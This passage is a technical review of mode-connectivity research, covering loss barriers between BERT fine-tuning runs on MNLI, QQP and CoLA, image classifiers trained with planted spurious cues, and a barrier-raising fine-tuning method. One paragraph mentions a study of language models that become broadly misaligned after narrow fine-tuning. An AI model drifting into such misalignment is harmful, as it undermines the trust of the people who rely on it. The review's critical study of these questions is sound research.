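The table gives each cluster's mean score on each task. The last two columns show how far the smaller cluster's mean and its best model fall below the larger cluster's mean, measured in the larger cluster's standard deviations. F1 combines precision and recall, and the Matthews coefficient is a correlation between predicted and true labels. Both equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

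| Task | Test set | Measure | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster | Mean below by | Best model below by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | MNLI validation | Accuracy | 0.844 | 0.839 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| MNLI | HANS lexical overlap | Accuracy | 0.301 | 0.096 | 1.86 | 1.30 |
| QQP | QQP validation | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 | 7.00 | 5.00 |
| QQP | PAWS-QQP | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 | 2.40 | 0.60 |
| CoLA | Familiar sources | Matthews | 0.601 | 0.600 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
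| CoLA | New sources | Matthews | 0.537 | 0.576 | −2.60 | −2.60 |

For MNLI, Juneja and colleagues use the last column to argue that the clusters separate more cleanly by strategy than by quality. Even the best of the 12 models is 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean on HANS, but only 1.0 below on MNLI. Comparing the cluster means supports the opposite conclusion, since they differ by 1.86 standard deviations on HANS and 2.50 on MNLI. The MNLI figures are also fragile, because they divide very small differences by a standard deviation rounded to 0.002. Allowing for rounding, the 2.50 could be anything from 1.6 to 4. We therefore can't tell from these MNLI results which of the two explanations is right.

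Juneja and colleagues also argue that quality can't be the underlying difference, because a model that was simply worse should do worse on both the constituent pairs and MNLI, yet models with higher accuracy on the constituent pairs tend to do worse on MNLI. But they also conjecture that those models never learned syntax, which is one way of being a worse model, so this argument doesn't separate the two explanations very well.

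On QQP, model quality, measured by in-domain score, tracks the clusters better than performance on PAWS does. The two clusters' scores are well separated on ordinary QQP examples, where the best model in the smaller cluster is 5 standard deviations below the larger cluster's mean. On PAWS the scores overlap, and the cluster means differ by only 0.012. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the PAWS rule may be the wrong description of how the clusters differ. They may be right, but this makes the hypothesis harder to test, since one can always suppose that two clusters differ in a strategy nobody has identified yet.

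Juneja and colleagues computed the convexity gaps and the in-domain scores on the same validation sets because the official test labels are not public. This flaw in the comparison favors quality as the explanation. For MNLI, they also computed gaps on the training data, which were also strongly related to accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs.

The lower-scoring models might also need more training. Juneja and colleagues checked this on QQP by clustering the models at three stages of fine-tuning. As training went on, models in the smaller cluster near the border drifted toward the larger cluster, but those near the smaller cluster's center moved closer to it. So some runs seem to stay in the smaller cluster, at least within the experiment's three passes through the data.

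Other studies suggest that quality and strategy can vary separately. *Generalization in NLI* (2021) reports that BERT models of the same size averaged 83.7% on MNLI with one training script and 84.0% with another, but their accuracy on HANS as a whole was 54% with the first and 69% with the second. Better models also do not always have lower barriers. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) found that linearly connected transformers consistently generalized better. But in experiments by Kwok and colleagues on QNLI, a task built from questions and possible answers, the most heavily pretrained BERT checkpoint had both the largest barriers and the best accuracy after fine-tuning, 91% against 84% for the least pretrained.

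### One grammar model in 48

CoLA is the only task where quality can't explain the split. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned 48 models, and one of them accounted for all the substantial convexity gaps. That model's in-domain score was almost exactly average, but it scored higher than all the others on sentences from new sources. Their text gives its in-domain deviation as 0.6 standard deviations, while their table gives 0.06. The means (0.601 and 0.600) and the standard deviation (0.017) support the table's figure.

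This is a striking coincidence if barriers are unrelated to strategy, but it is only one model. An outlier picked at random would be the best of the 48 with probability 1/48, and either the best or the worst with probability 1/24. Juneja and colleagues also chose the training script for this task because it produced more pronounced barriers than the one they used for MNLI and QQP. They think luck probably determined whether a second cluster appeared.

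The outlier also generalizes better than the main group, whereas the smaller clusters on MNLI and QQP do worse on their diagnostic sets. So even if a barrier indicates that two models use different strategies, it doesn't indicate which strategy generalizes better.

### Distance between weights

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two networks in weight space. Computing it requires no data or forward passes, yet Juneja and colleagues found that it clusters the MNLI models about as well as the convexity gap does and also predicts their behavior well. The humps may therefore merely reflect how far apart two models are. In the extreme case they describe, all the models sit on the rim of one round hill rather than in separate basins, and the height of the loss between two models depends only on the distance between them.

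Their reply is that distance and convexity gap are related differently within clusters and between them. They plotted distance against gap for all pairs of models, then fitted one line to pairs within a cluster and another to pairs from different clusters. The line was steeper within clusters, so a given increase in the gap went with a larger increase in distance. They take this as a sign that a model's basin matters in addition to distance, though they note that the two kinds of pair are not sharply separated in the plot.

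The reply is weak, because a single curved relationship would also give different slopes. Suppose the gap is always d²/100, where d is the distance, whether or not the two models share a cluster. Let pairs within a cluster be 2 to 4 units apart, and pairs across clusters 6 to 8. Within clusters, the gap grows from 0.04 to 0.16 as the distance grows by 2, so plotting distance against gap gives a slope of about 17. Across clusters, the gap grows from 0.36 to 0.64, which gives a slope of about 7. The within-cluster line is steeper, as Juneja and colleagues observed. Such a relationship is quite plausible, since Singh and colleagues' estimate of the barrier grows with the squared distance. A more convincing test would compare pairs at the same distance and check whether the gap is larger when the two models come from different clusters.

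Evidence from other models suggests that the distance between two models' weights doesn't always determine the barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues found that distance and barrier were strongly related in small image classifiers, but almost unrelated in BERT models fine-tuned on QNLI or CoLA. The relationship was clearer in OLMo than in BERT. BERT's barriers did correlate with how differently two models represented the same inputs in their last layer, which is closer than weight distance to a difference in what the models compute.

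Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, separate distance from barrier more cleanly. They trained pairs of small GPT-2 language models from scratch with the same starting weights and data, except that one model in each pair saw a different passage in one row of one batch early in training. By the end, the weights in a pair were 44% as far apart as those of two models with different random seeds, but the barrier between them was only 3% as high. If barrier height were proportional to squared distance, it would have been about 19% as high. The comparison isn't perfect, because models with different seeds also order their neurons differently, which adds to both their distance and their barrier.

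So two models can be far apart with hardly any barrier between them. But among the original 100 MNLI models, distance and convexity gap are so closely correlated that we can't tell from the published analysis which one is linked to strategy. If it is distance, the models still fall into two groups that behave differently, but the loss between models would add little to what comparing their weights already shows.

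### RoBERTa and head-first training

RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different objective and different settings. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa models on MNLI, the models did significantly better than BERT on the lexical overlap pairs. The convexity gaps between them were about as large as those between the BERT models, but they did not divide the models into two groups or any other clear clusters. A large gap between two models is therefore weak evidence on its own that they use different strategies. The BERT result was informative because the gaps corresponded to differences in behavior.

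The clusters also faded when Juneja and colleagues first trained only the classifier on top (the head), with the pretrained weights frozen, and then trained the whole network. Training a linear head alone is a convex problem, so every run should arrive at nearly the same head before the other weights start to move. With this change, the gaps shrank and the strong clustering disappeared, apart from a slight outlier.

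However, accuracy on the lexical overlap pairs changed only slightly. This fits the earlier finding that most of the variation in this accuracy is within the larger cluster, so removing the smaller cluster would leave most of that variation.

The experiment suggests that the head's random starting weights help determine which basin a run enters. They can't be the only influence, because one run in the CoLA experiment ended up apart from the rest even though all the runs apparently started with the same head and differed only in data order. Starting weights also mattered in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models* (Qin, Qian and colleagues, 2022), which trained only small added modules, called adapters, and kept the pretrained network frozen. Accuracy dropped sharply between models whose adapters had started from different random weights, but barely dropped between models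 that differed only in data order.

Juneja and colleagues think that pretraining gives a model a starting point from which some basins are easier to reach than others, and that small random differences in fine-tuning determine which one it reaches. Fine-tuning can reach a few basins from BERT's starting point, whereas the pretrained image classifiers studied by Neyshabur and colleagues seemed to reach only one. Because of the RoBERTa result, Juneja and colleagues suspect that clusters like BERT's may indicate that a model would still benefit from more pretraining.

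The evidence on that last point is mixed. Qin and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa model from scratch and fine-tuned pairs of copies on MNLI from successive checkpoints. Connectivity improved with pretraining, and after 6,250 steps, about 5% of the computation used to pretrain BERT, accuracy no longer dropped between the copies. But the BERT and OLMo results of Kwok and colleagues suggest the opposite, and their results for vision transformers may too. Of the four vision transformers they tested, the model with an extra round of training on ImageNet had the largest barriers, ten times those of an otherwise similar model without it. Perhaps early pretraining makes fine-tuning more consistent and very long pretraining can partly reverse this, but no one has followed one model through both phases while also testing its strategy.

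Qin and colleagues may also have missed some basins, because they averaged only three runs per setting and did not test the models on HANS. In the original set of 100 BERT models, 1,056 of the 4,950 pairs, or 21%, have one model in each cluster. Three pairs drawn at random would include no such pair about half the time.

### No replication on newer models

No study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have repeated the BERT experiment on a newer language model by clustering many fine-tuning runs based on the loss between them and comparing their strategies on a diagnostic set. Kwok and colleagues come closest, since they include OLMo, but they did not measure strategies. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) cites the BERT finding as established without retesting it.

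Cost is one likely reason. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that large models are rarely compared across several random seeds because fine-tuning them is expensive, and its own experiments used three seeds. If a newer model had a minority cluster as small as BERT's, a set of three runs would include one from that cluster only about a third of the time.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied models that become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on a narrow task. They varied the learning schedule to look for other minima that fit the narrow task equally well but left the model better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong examples. They did not measure barriers between the models, so their result is only weak evidence about whether such models form clusters.

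Newer models still take shortcuts, so a replication would have something to measure. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024) found that fine-tuned Llama models were more robust than smaller language models but still learned spurious cues, and that Llama 3 was not necessarily more resistant to them than Llama 2. Word overlap remains a problem. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even models trained to judge similarity of meaning have trouble when two sentences share most of their words but differ in a detail or in how the things they describe are related.

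## Image classifiers trained with and without a planted cue

Juneja and colleagues had to work out after training which rule each BERT model followed, and their models also differed in quality. Lubana and colleagues, in work first posted in 2022 and published in 2023, instead created the difference through the training data, by planting an artificial cue in photographs and training some image classifiers with the cue and others without it. They then tested networks whose weights lie on the straight lines between the weights of the trained classifiers.

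### Invariance as a test of mechanism

The definitions assume an idealized process that turns a list of hidden factors, z = (z₁, …, z_m), into an image and its label. One factor might be the shape of an animal and another the background. Different lists always give different images, so in principle one could recover the factors from an image, change one of them and generate the altered image.

A unit intervention A_i sets factor z_i to a chosen value α and leaves the other factors alone. Let D be the dataset and D(i, α) the same dataset after this change, with the original labels. A network with weights θ is invariant to A_i if the change makes no difference to its loss, on average over the possible values of α:

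L(θ; D) = average over α of L(θ; D(i, α)).

I(θ) is the set of interventions to which a network with parameters θ is invariant. Two networks are mechanistically similar if I(θ₁) = I(θ₂), and dissimilar otherwise.

Lubana and colleagues argue that testing the factors one at a time is enough, because a network that is invariant to two interventions separately must be invariant to both together. This can fail when cues are redundant. Suppose a two-class classifier decides by majority vote among three cues that always agree in the training data. Randomizing one cue doesn't change the answer, because the other two still agree. The classifier therefore meets the definition of invariance to each cue, even though its answer depends entirely on the three cues. But randomizing two cues at once can change the answer.

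The paper also defines mechanistic connectivity, which is stricter than ordinary mode connectivity. Two networks are mechanistically connected along a path if the path has no barrier on any of the altered datasets. All networks on such a path would respond to the interventions in the same way. The formal definition also requires both end networks to have low loss on every altered dataset. Read literally, this requirement excludes any network that depends on an altered attribute, even when paired with itself, so the definition fits the experiments better without it.

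### Boxes, colors and clothes

Lubana and colleagues made three datasets. In the first, the cue is a 3 × 3 pixel box in a CIFAR-10 photograph, and the position of the box depends on the class. The second uses CIFAR-100 and numbers its 100 classes with two digits. The color of the box gives the first digit and its position gives the second. The third, Dominoes, follows a 2020 design by Shah and colleagues. It joins each CIFAR-10 photograph to a picture from Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing, so that each class of photograph comes with its own class of clothing.

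These cues are much easier to learn than what a truck or a frog looks like, and neural networks tend to learn simple patterns first. Lubana and colleagues varied the share of training images that carried the cue. If every image carries it, the network can classify them without learning anything about the photographed objects. If only 60% do, the network still has to recognize the objects in the other 40%.

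Four versions of the test set show what a network has learned. In the fourth, the correct label is the one the cue indicates.

| Test images | Network that relies on the cue | Network that ignores the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Cue present | High accuracy | Usual accuracy |
| Cue removed | Depends on what else it learned | Usual accuracy |
| Cue randomized | Low accuracy | Usual accuracy |
| Photograph randomized, cue kept | High accuracy | About as good as guessing |

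A network can be invariant to randomizing a cue but not to removing it. Lubana and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on just 2,500 Dominoes photographs without the clothing. It classified 48.5% of photographs correctly when the clothing was absent and 31% when it was present, whether or not the clothing matched the label. The network hadn't learned to predict anything from the clothing, but the unfamiliar pictures still disrupted it. It therefore counts as invariant to the clothing only if removal isn't one of the interventions tested.

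### Networks with separate training

The first experiment compared networks trained with the cue to networks trained without it, using two standard designs, ResNet-18 and VGG-13. Each network trained from scratch for 100 passes through the data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, started at 0.1 and fell tenfold after 40 passes and again after 80.

The four tests confirmed that the two kinds of network relied on different features. Randomizing the cue substantially reduced the accuracy of the cue-reliant networks but did not change that of the cue-free networks.

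Lubana and colleagues then looked for low-loss paths between the two kinds. Besides the straight line, they tried quadratic curves of the form

γ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ₁₂ + t²θ₂, with t running from 0 to 1.

Here θ₁₂ is a third set of weights that bends the curve. Training it with the method of Garipov and colleagues worked for both designs. A curve with a single bend connected a cue-reliant network to a cue-free one, but the straight line between them had a barrier.

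The existence of a path is unsurprising. Lubana and colleagues cite a theorem by Simsek and colleagues (2021) that a continuous path of zero loss connects any two perfect solutions if each layer has at least one neuron more than the task requires. The theorem holds for certain smooth activation functions and does not limit how winding the path may be, so the new finding is that the paths can be as simple as quadratic curves.

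The curves kept accuracy steady only on the kind of data used to find them. On the other test sets, accuracy changed along each curve, so the networks on a curve differed in how much they relied on the cue. The experiments showed no mechanistic connectivity between the two kinds of network.

The straight line still had a barrier after permutation alignment by activation matching, which goes through the network layer by layer and pairs neurons that respond alike to the same images. The difference in mechanism may not be the only remaining cause, because Ainsworth and colleagues found that a barrier remained between ResNets of standard width even when both had trained on the same ordinary data. The experiment needed a control pair of cue-free networks from different random starts, aligned by the same method. The plots of separately trained image classifiers all pair a cue-reliant network with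 a cue-free one, so we can't tell how much of the barrier comes from the cue.

### Fine-tuning on photographs without the cue

The second experiment avoids most of this difficulty because one network is a further-trained version of the other. Lubana and colleagues trained a cue-reliant network for another 100 passes on photographs without the cue, then compared the network before and after. They repeated this with different initial learning rates and different proportions of cue images in the original training data.

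With a small or medium learning rate, the fine-tuned network stayed linearly connected to the original on images with the cue. It also responded to the four tests much as the original did, so 100 passes through clean data had not removed its reliance on the cue. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared on the line between the two networks, and the fine-tuned network no longer relied on the cue.

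When every original training image had carried the cue, a barrier appeared at all learning rates, even small ones, and the networks' behavior changed too. Lubana and colleagues explain that these networks had learned to ignore the photographed objects completely, so fine-tuning on images without the cue had to create a new mechanism.

Fine-tuning on clean data may not be enough to stop a classifier from relying on the planted cue. A large learning rate can remove that reliance, but it tends to destroy useful features too, and with them much of the benefit of the original training. The paper therefore proposes a fine-tuning method that deliberately raises a loss barrier between the original and fine-tuned networks.

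A related experiment indicates roughly how large these effects are. Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on only 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 photographs, with an initial learning rate of 0.001 (small) or 0.01 (medium). The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. The last row shows results for a network trained from scratch on the same photographs, so it never saw a cue.

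| Original images with the cue | Learning rate | Cue removed | Cue present | Cue randomized | Photograph randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Small | 75.8 | 98.7 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| 60% | Medium | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| 90% | Small | 64.7 | 97.9 | 15.3 | 90.7 |
| 90% | Medium | 67.2 | 95.4 | 49.6 | 46.6 |
| None, trained from scratch | – | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.7 |

With the small learning rate, the networks predicted the class indicated by the box about 90% of the time even when the photograph showed something else. They also recognized the objects quite well without the box. So a network can have both mechanisms and use the easier one when they conflict, which testing only on photographs without the box would not reveal.

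The network in the fourth row is harder to classify. It got about half of the images right when either the cue or the photograph was random, so it used both and is strictly invariant to neither. But the network in the third row isn't strictly invariant to either, since randomizing the photograph lowers its accuracy by 7 points. Applied strictly, the definition makes the two networks mechanistically similar because they have the same set of invariances, although the fourth-row network scores 49.6% with a randomized cue and the third-row network 15.3%. Setting a threshold for how large a drop in accuracy counts as a lack of invariance would avoid this, but then whether the networks count as similar would depend on the threshold.

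The tests also cannot show which features of the photograph a network uses, because randomizing the photograph changes all of them at once. Two cue-free networks would count as similar even if one recognized animals by their outlines and the other by their fur.

### Which way the conjecture runs

From these results, Lubana and colleagues propose Conjecture 1, which states that if two minimizers θ₁ and θ₂ of the loss L(f(D; θ)) on a dataset D cannot be connected linearly, up to architectural symmetries, then the models f(·; θ₁) and f(·; θ₂) are mechanistically dissimilar. A minimizer is any set of weights whose loss on D is below some small threshold, and the paper is mainly concerned with those that SGD finds.

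This is the contrapositive of the necessity claim. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge that networks with different mechanisms can also be linearly connected, pointing out that the average of any two solutions to a system of linear equations is also a solution. The model with two cues and two weights is one example.

Other texts state the claim the other way round, treating linear connectivity as sufficient for mechanistic similarity. The abstract of the workshop version, *A Mechanistic Lens on Mode Connectivity*, says that linearly connected networks are mechanistically similar. The LessWrong post *speculative inferences about path dependence in llm* cites the published paper for the same claim. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026), which studies methods for making a trained model forget part of its data, also cites it this way and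 takes stronger linear connectivity as a sign of greater mechanistic similarity. But Cheng and Amiri also found a low-loss path between two models that had undergone this process along which forgetting and retained knowledge hardly changed, while a measure of privacy leakage ranged from −100 to +100. This result shows why the direction of the claim matters, though it is not a clean counterexample because their paths include curves as well as straight lines.

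Because of the conjecture's direction, only a pair of networks with the same mechanism and a barrier between them could refute it. Every pair in the first experiment consisted of a cue-reliant network and a cue-free one, so no loss measured along the line between them could have refuted the conjecture. Those pairs instead test the sufficiency claim, because a flat loss along the line would have refuted it.

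Only pairs of networks that behave alike and are connected can support Conjecture 1. Among the image classifiers, the only such pairs are networks before and after gentle fine-tuning. These pairs fit the conjecture, but one network is a slightly modified version of the other, so we would expect no barrier between them even if barriers had nothing to do with mechanism.

Lubana and colleagues write in the abstract that they demonstrate the implication, but in the body of the paper they call it a conjecture, which is more accurate.

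### The argument for one hidden layer

In an appendix, Lubana and colleagues set out to prove the conjecture for a simple case. The network has one hidden layer of N ReLU neurons and outputs their average:

f(x; W) = (1/N) · [relu(w₁·x) + … + relu(w_N·x)].

Training adjusts only the input weights w₁, …, w_N. The data contain several attributes that each predict the label perfectly but differ in complexity, measured by a number K. For K = 0, a single threshold separates the two classes. For K = 4, the attribute takes values near −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the label alternates from one value to the next, so a classifier needs four thresholds.

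The first step shows that two linearly connected networks must have neurons that switch on for the same inputs. Suppose both networks fit the data perfectly and the loss is zero all along the line. For a given input, the output is then the same at every point of the line. Each neuron's contribution either changes at a constant rate along the line or has one upward bend, where the neuron switches on or off. The network adds up the contributions with equal positive weights, so upward bends can't cancel. If the total is constant, there are no bends, and no neuron switches on or off along the way. (Lubana and colleagues get the same result by taking a derivative.)

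The second step relies on earlier research on simplicity bias. If a dataset contains several perfect predictors, gradient descent is expected to produce a network that uses only the simplest one.

The third step is that networks using attributes of different complexity have neurons that are active for different fractions of the inputs, so no reordering can match the neurons of one network to those of the other. The two networks therefore cannot be linearly connected, by the first step.

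The resulting theorem is that if two networks rely on attributes of different complexity, no reordering of neurons connects them linearly. This is a restricted form of the sufficiency claim. In the theorem, different mechanisms imply a barrier, whereas in Conjecture 1 a barrier implies different mechanisms. The paper treats the theorem as confirming the conjecture in this simple case, but confirming it would require a separate proof that networks with the same mechanism are always connected.

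No such proof is possible without further conditions. A counterexample needs only networks of this type with three neurons and a single input x. Let the label be 1 at x = 1 and x = −1, and 0 at x = 0. Network A has weights (3, −1.5, −1.5) and network B has weights (1.5, 1.5, −3). Both compute |x|, so they fit the data perfectly and respond identically to every change of the input. But A has one neuron for positive inputs and two for negative ones, and B has the reverse. Even with the best reordering of B, (1.5, −3, 1.5), averaging it with A gives (2.25, −2.25, 0), which outputs 0.75 where the label is 1, so no reordering of the neurons removes the barrier.

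A defender of the conjecture can reply that SGD rarely finds such lopsided solutions in a wide layer. With hundreds of neurons and random starting weights, about half the neurons in each network should end up on each side, so the mismatch would be small. The paper's experiment with 512 neurons fits this reply. Two networks with different starting weights, both using the attribute with K = 4, were linearly connected after permutation alignment. A network trained on the K = 0 attribute alone and one that had both attributes available were linearly connected without any reordering. A network using K = 0 and one using K = 4 were not connected even after alignment. This small experiment includes the control that the image experiments lack, and its results agree with both the necessity and sufficiency claims.

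The theorem has gaps. In the third step, the probability that a neuron is active is 1/(2K), which is undefined for K = 0, one of the two complexities in the experiment. The first step holds only if all output weights are positive. In an ordinary network some are negative, so an upward bend in one neuron's contribution can cancel a downward bend in another's.

The theorem also doesn't cover two different attributes of the same complexity. Networks that use them could have matching neurons and be linearly connected despite their different mechanisms. Lubana and colleagues consider this case unrealistic because, they argue, SGD would learn both of two equally simple predictors in a dataset, so no network would rely on just one. That is plausible for two networks that both train on data containing both predictors. But one network could train on data where only the first predictor works and another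 on data where only the second does, and both would then do well on data that contain both. Lubana and colleagues also used different training data to make their cue-reliant and cue-free networks.

### Other sources of a barrier

In the fine-tuning experiment, the large learning rate came with both a barrier and a change in behavior. The conjecture links the two, but the learning rate could have caused each separately.

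Later work gives reasons to take this possibility seriously. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks on several datasets with spurious cues, including a version of Dominoes. Networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on the cues. The researchers attribute this to a network with a large learning rate soon becoming very confident. It then makes confident mistakes on the few training images where the cue points to the wrong class, and those images dominate the loss until the network stops relying on the cue. This can't be exactly what happened in the fine-tuning experiment, because the new training data there contained no cues and so no conflicts. But it shows that the learning rate can change a network's reliance on a cue in more than one way.

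The learning rate also affects barriers when there is no planted cue. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, split the training images at random into two halves with the same mix of classes. They then trained two copies of a network from the same starting weights, one on each half. In small batches of 32 images, VGG and ResNet networks ended up with barriers between the copies. The barriers shrank with a smaller learning rate or a larger batch, and in some settings they disappeared. Hepburn and colleagues attribute this to the noise in SGD, for which they use the estimate

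g = ε(N/B − 1),

where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training images and B the batch size. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 reduces this noise a hundredfold.

These results are also a problem for Conjecture 1. The copies were trained on random halves of the same dataset, so they should have learned much the same things and have the same invariances. If they do, the barriers between them are counterexamples to the conjecture, unless some symmetry can remove those barriers. Hepburn and colleagues did not test the invariances or try permutation alignment, so the copies may have learned different mechanisms, or reordering their neurons might remove the barriers.

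Some evidence suggests that the learning rate is not the whole explanation. When every original training image carried the cue, even a small learning rate produced a barrier and a change in behavior, whereas networks trained with a less reliable cue showed neither at the same rate. But a network that has learned nothing about the objects starts fine-tuning with a very high loss, so its weights probably move much farther, and distance alone could produce a barrier. A better test would fine-tune a cue-reliant network with a large learning rate on images that still carry the cue. This would not push the network to stop using the cue, so a barrier could not be due to a change of mechanism as the four tests measure it. Lubana and colleagues did not run this test, because they fine-tuned only on images without the cue.

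Yunis provides evidence from the weights themselves. Any weight matrix is a sum of simple components, each defined by a pair of directions called singular vectors, and the strongest components matter most for performance. In linearly connected copies of a network, the strongest components point in similar directions. When Yunis made increasingly large random changes to the weights during training, this agreement disappeared along with the connectivity. Yunis suggests that averaging two networks preserves the components they share and weakens the others, so performance suffers only if the important components differ. This would explain why a barrier appears between networks that differ internally. But the random changes could have caused both effects independently, and components that point in different directions could still serve the same generalization strategy.

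## Fine-tuning that raises a barrier to remove a spurious cue

Lubana and colleagues propose connectivity-based fine-tuning, which tests by intervention whether a barrier and a change of mechanism are linked or only occur together. The method forces a barrier between a network that relies on a spurious cue and its fine-tuned copy. If a barrier always means that two networks use different mechanisms, this must change the copy's mechanism.

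### The loss, term by term

The method starts from a cue-reliant network with weights θ_C and trains a copy with weights θ. It needs the original labeled training images, D_C, and a small labeled set of clean images without the cue, D_NC. The two sets don't have to show the same objects. For K classes, the loss is

L(θ) = L_CE(D_NC; θ) + L_B + (1/K) · L_I.

L_CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is low when the network gives the correct class a high probability. This term trains the network to recognize the objects in the clean images.

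L_B is the barrier term:

L_B = average over t of | 1 − L_CE(D_C; (1 − t)θ + tθ_C) |.

At each step, the method picks a random point on the line between the new network (t = 0) and the original (t = 1) and measures the loss there on the original images. This loss starts close to 0, so training lowers L_B by raising the loss toward 1. The cap of 1 is necessary because cross-entropy has no upper limit, and a term that rewarded high loss without a cap could grow until it dominated the other two. A cross-entropy of 1 is fairly modest, since it corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 37%, while guessing evenly among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3.

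L_I is the invariance term:

L_I = sum over classes k of ‖ mean features of class k in D_C − mean features of class k in D_NC ‖².

The features are the activations in the network's last hidden layer. This term is large if pictures of trucks with the cue produce different average features from pictures of trucks without it. Because the term compares class averages, it doesn't require the same photograph with and without the cue.

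Unlike the usual definition of a loss barrier, L_B does not account for the losses at the two ends of the line. If the loss on D_C rises steadily from 0 at the original network to 1 at the new one, the line has no barrier, but L_B still falls from 1 to 0.5.

L_B also depends heavily on the new network's own loss. Lubana and colleagues draw t from a bell curve centered on the midpoint, but wide enough that a point at the new network is about 0.6 times as likely as the midpoint. They also multiply the gradient at each point by 1 − t, which is largest at the new network. L_B therefore directly penalizes the new network for doing well on the original images, most of which carry the cue. That penalty could change the network's behavior even if barriers had nothing to do with mechanisms.

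### Results with 2,500 clean images

Lubana and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on 47,500 images, of which 60% to 90% carried a cue, and kept 2,500 clean images for fine-tuning. They compared their method with plain fine-tuning, last-layer retraining and head-first fine-tuning. Last-layer retraining replaces the network's final layer with a random one and trains only that layer. Head-first fine-tuning does the same and then trains the whole network. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues proposed head-first fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) because fine-tuning all the layers at once can damage useful features.

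The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. Plain fine-tuning used the medium learning rate. In the last column, the cue determines the correct answer.

| Original training data | Method | Cue removed | Cue present | Cue randomized | Photograph randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 60% with cue | Plain fine-tuning | 75.7 | 98.4 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
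| | Head-first fine-tuning | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| | Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.75 |
| CIFAR-100, 90% with cue | Plain fine-tuning | 25.2 | 79.2 | 9.8 | 57.9 |
| | Last-layer retraining | 18.9 | 75.1 | 9.1 | 58.7 |
| | Head-first fine-tuning | 18.7 | 28.6 | 4.4 | 19.6 |
| | Connectivity-based | 28.5 | 72.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 |

On CIFAR-10, connectivity-based fine-tuning almost completely removed the network's reliance on the box. Accuracy was about the same with the box removed, present or randomized, and the network picked the class indicated by the box no more often than chance. Its accuracy on clean images was only 1.6 percentage points lower than with plain fine-tuning. The network also kept much of what it had learned from the original images, since it did far better than the network trained from scratch on clean images.

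The result on CIFAR-100 was much weaker when 90% of the images carried the cue. Randomized-cue accuracy was more than twice as high as with plain fine-tuning, but the network still picked the class indicated by the cue 46.0% of the time, compared with 1% for random guessing. Perhaps the original network had learned too little about the objects, since only 4,750 of its training images, or about 48 per class, lacked the cue. The method did better on CIFAR-100 when 60% of the images carried the cue. Accuracy was then 36.4% with a randomized cue, and the network picked the cue's class 14.6% of the time with a randomized photograph.

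### Removing reliance on a cue without a barrier

The comparison is not quite fair to last-layer retraining. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) designed the method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* for data in which the cue is present but uninformative. For example, they retrained the last layer of a bird classifier on a set with equal numbers of each kind of bird on land and on water, so the background no longer helped predict the bird.

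Retraining the last layer on images without the cue doesn't train it to ignore the cue. If a feature responds both to trucks and to the box that marks truck images, retraining on images without boxes will link that feature to the truck class, and a box will still activate the feature. Connectivity-based fine-tuning also uses the original images, whereas the other methods use only the clean ones.

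Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that last-layer retraining works mainly because its retraining set is better balanced than the original training data. When the two sets had the same balance, retraining gave no improvement. The results of Lubana and colleagues therefore don't show that their method would beat last-layer retraining on balanced data.

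Last-layer retraining on balanced data can work very well. When Kirichenko and colleagues applied it to the bird classifier, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. They explain that the network had already learned to recognize the birds but gave too much weight to the background. Even a network trained with no mismatched backgrounds, which scored only 38.4% on the worst combination, scored 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain gray.

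The method worked less well on pictures that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck when the digit perfectly predicted the label during training. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined it on medical data and concluded that retrained networks can still be susceptible to spurious cues.

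Last-layer retraining is also a counterexample to the sufficiency claim, because it cannot create a barrier. Training only the last layer is a convex problem, so on any dataset, the loss along the line between the old and new networks never exceeds the weighted average of their losses. Their convexity gap is also zero. Yet the two bird classifiers differ by 18 percentage points in accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, so they follow different generalization strategies.

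This is the same argument as for the linear model with two cues, applied to the last layer of a ResNet-50. A defender of the sufficiency claim could reply that the two networks compute the same features and only weight them differently. That reply requires defining mechanisms so that two networks can share them even if one network relies on the background much more than the other.

### What the barrier term does alone

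To separate the effects of the barrier and invariance terms, Lubana and colleagues repeated their experiment with each term removed. The next table gives percent accuracy for networks whose original training data had the cue in 70% of images. The rows with neither term show plain fine-tuning at the medium learning rate.

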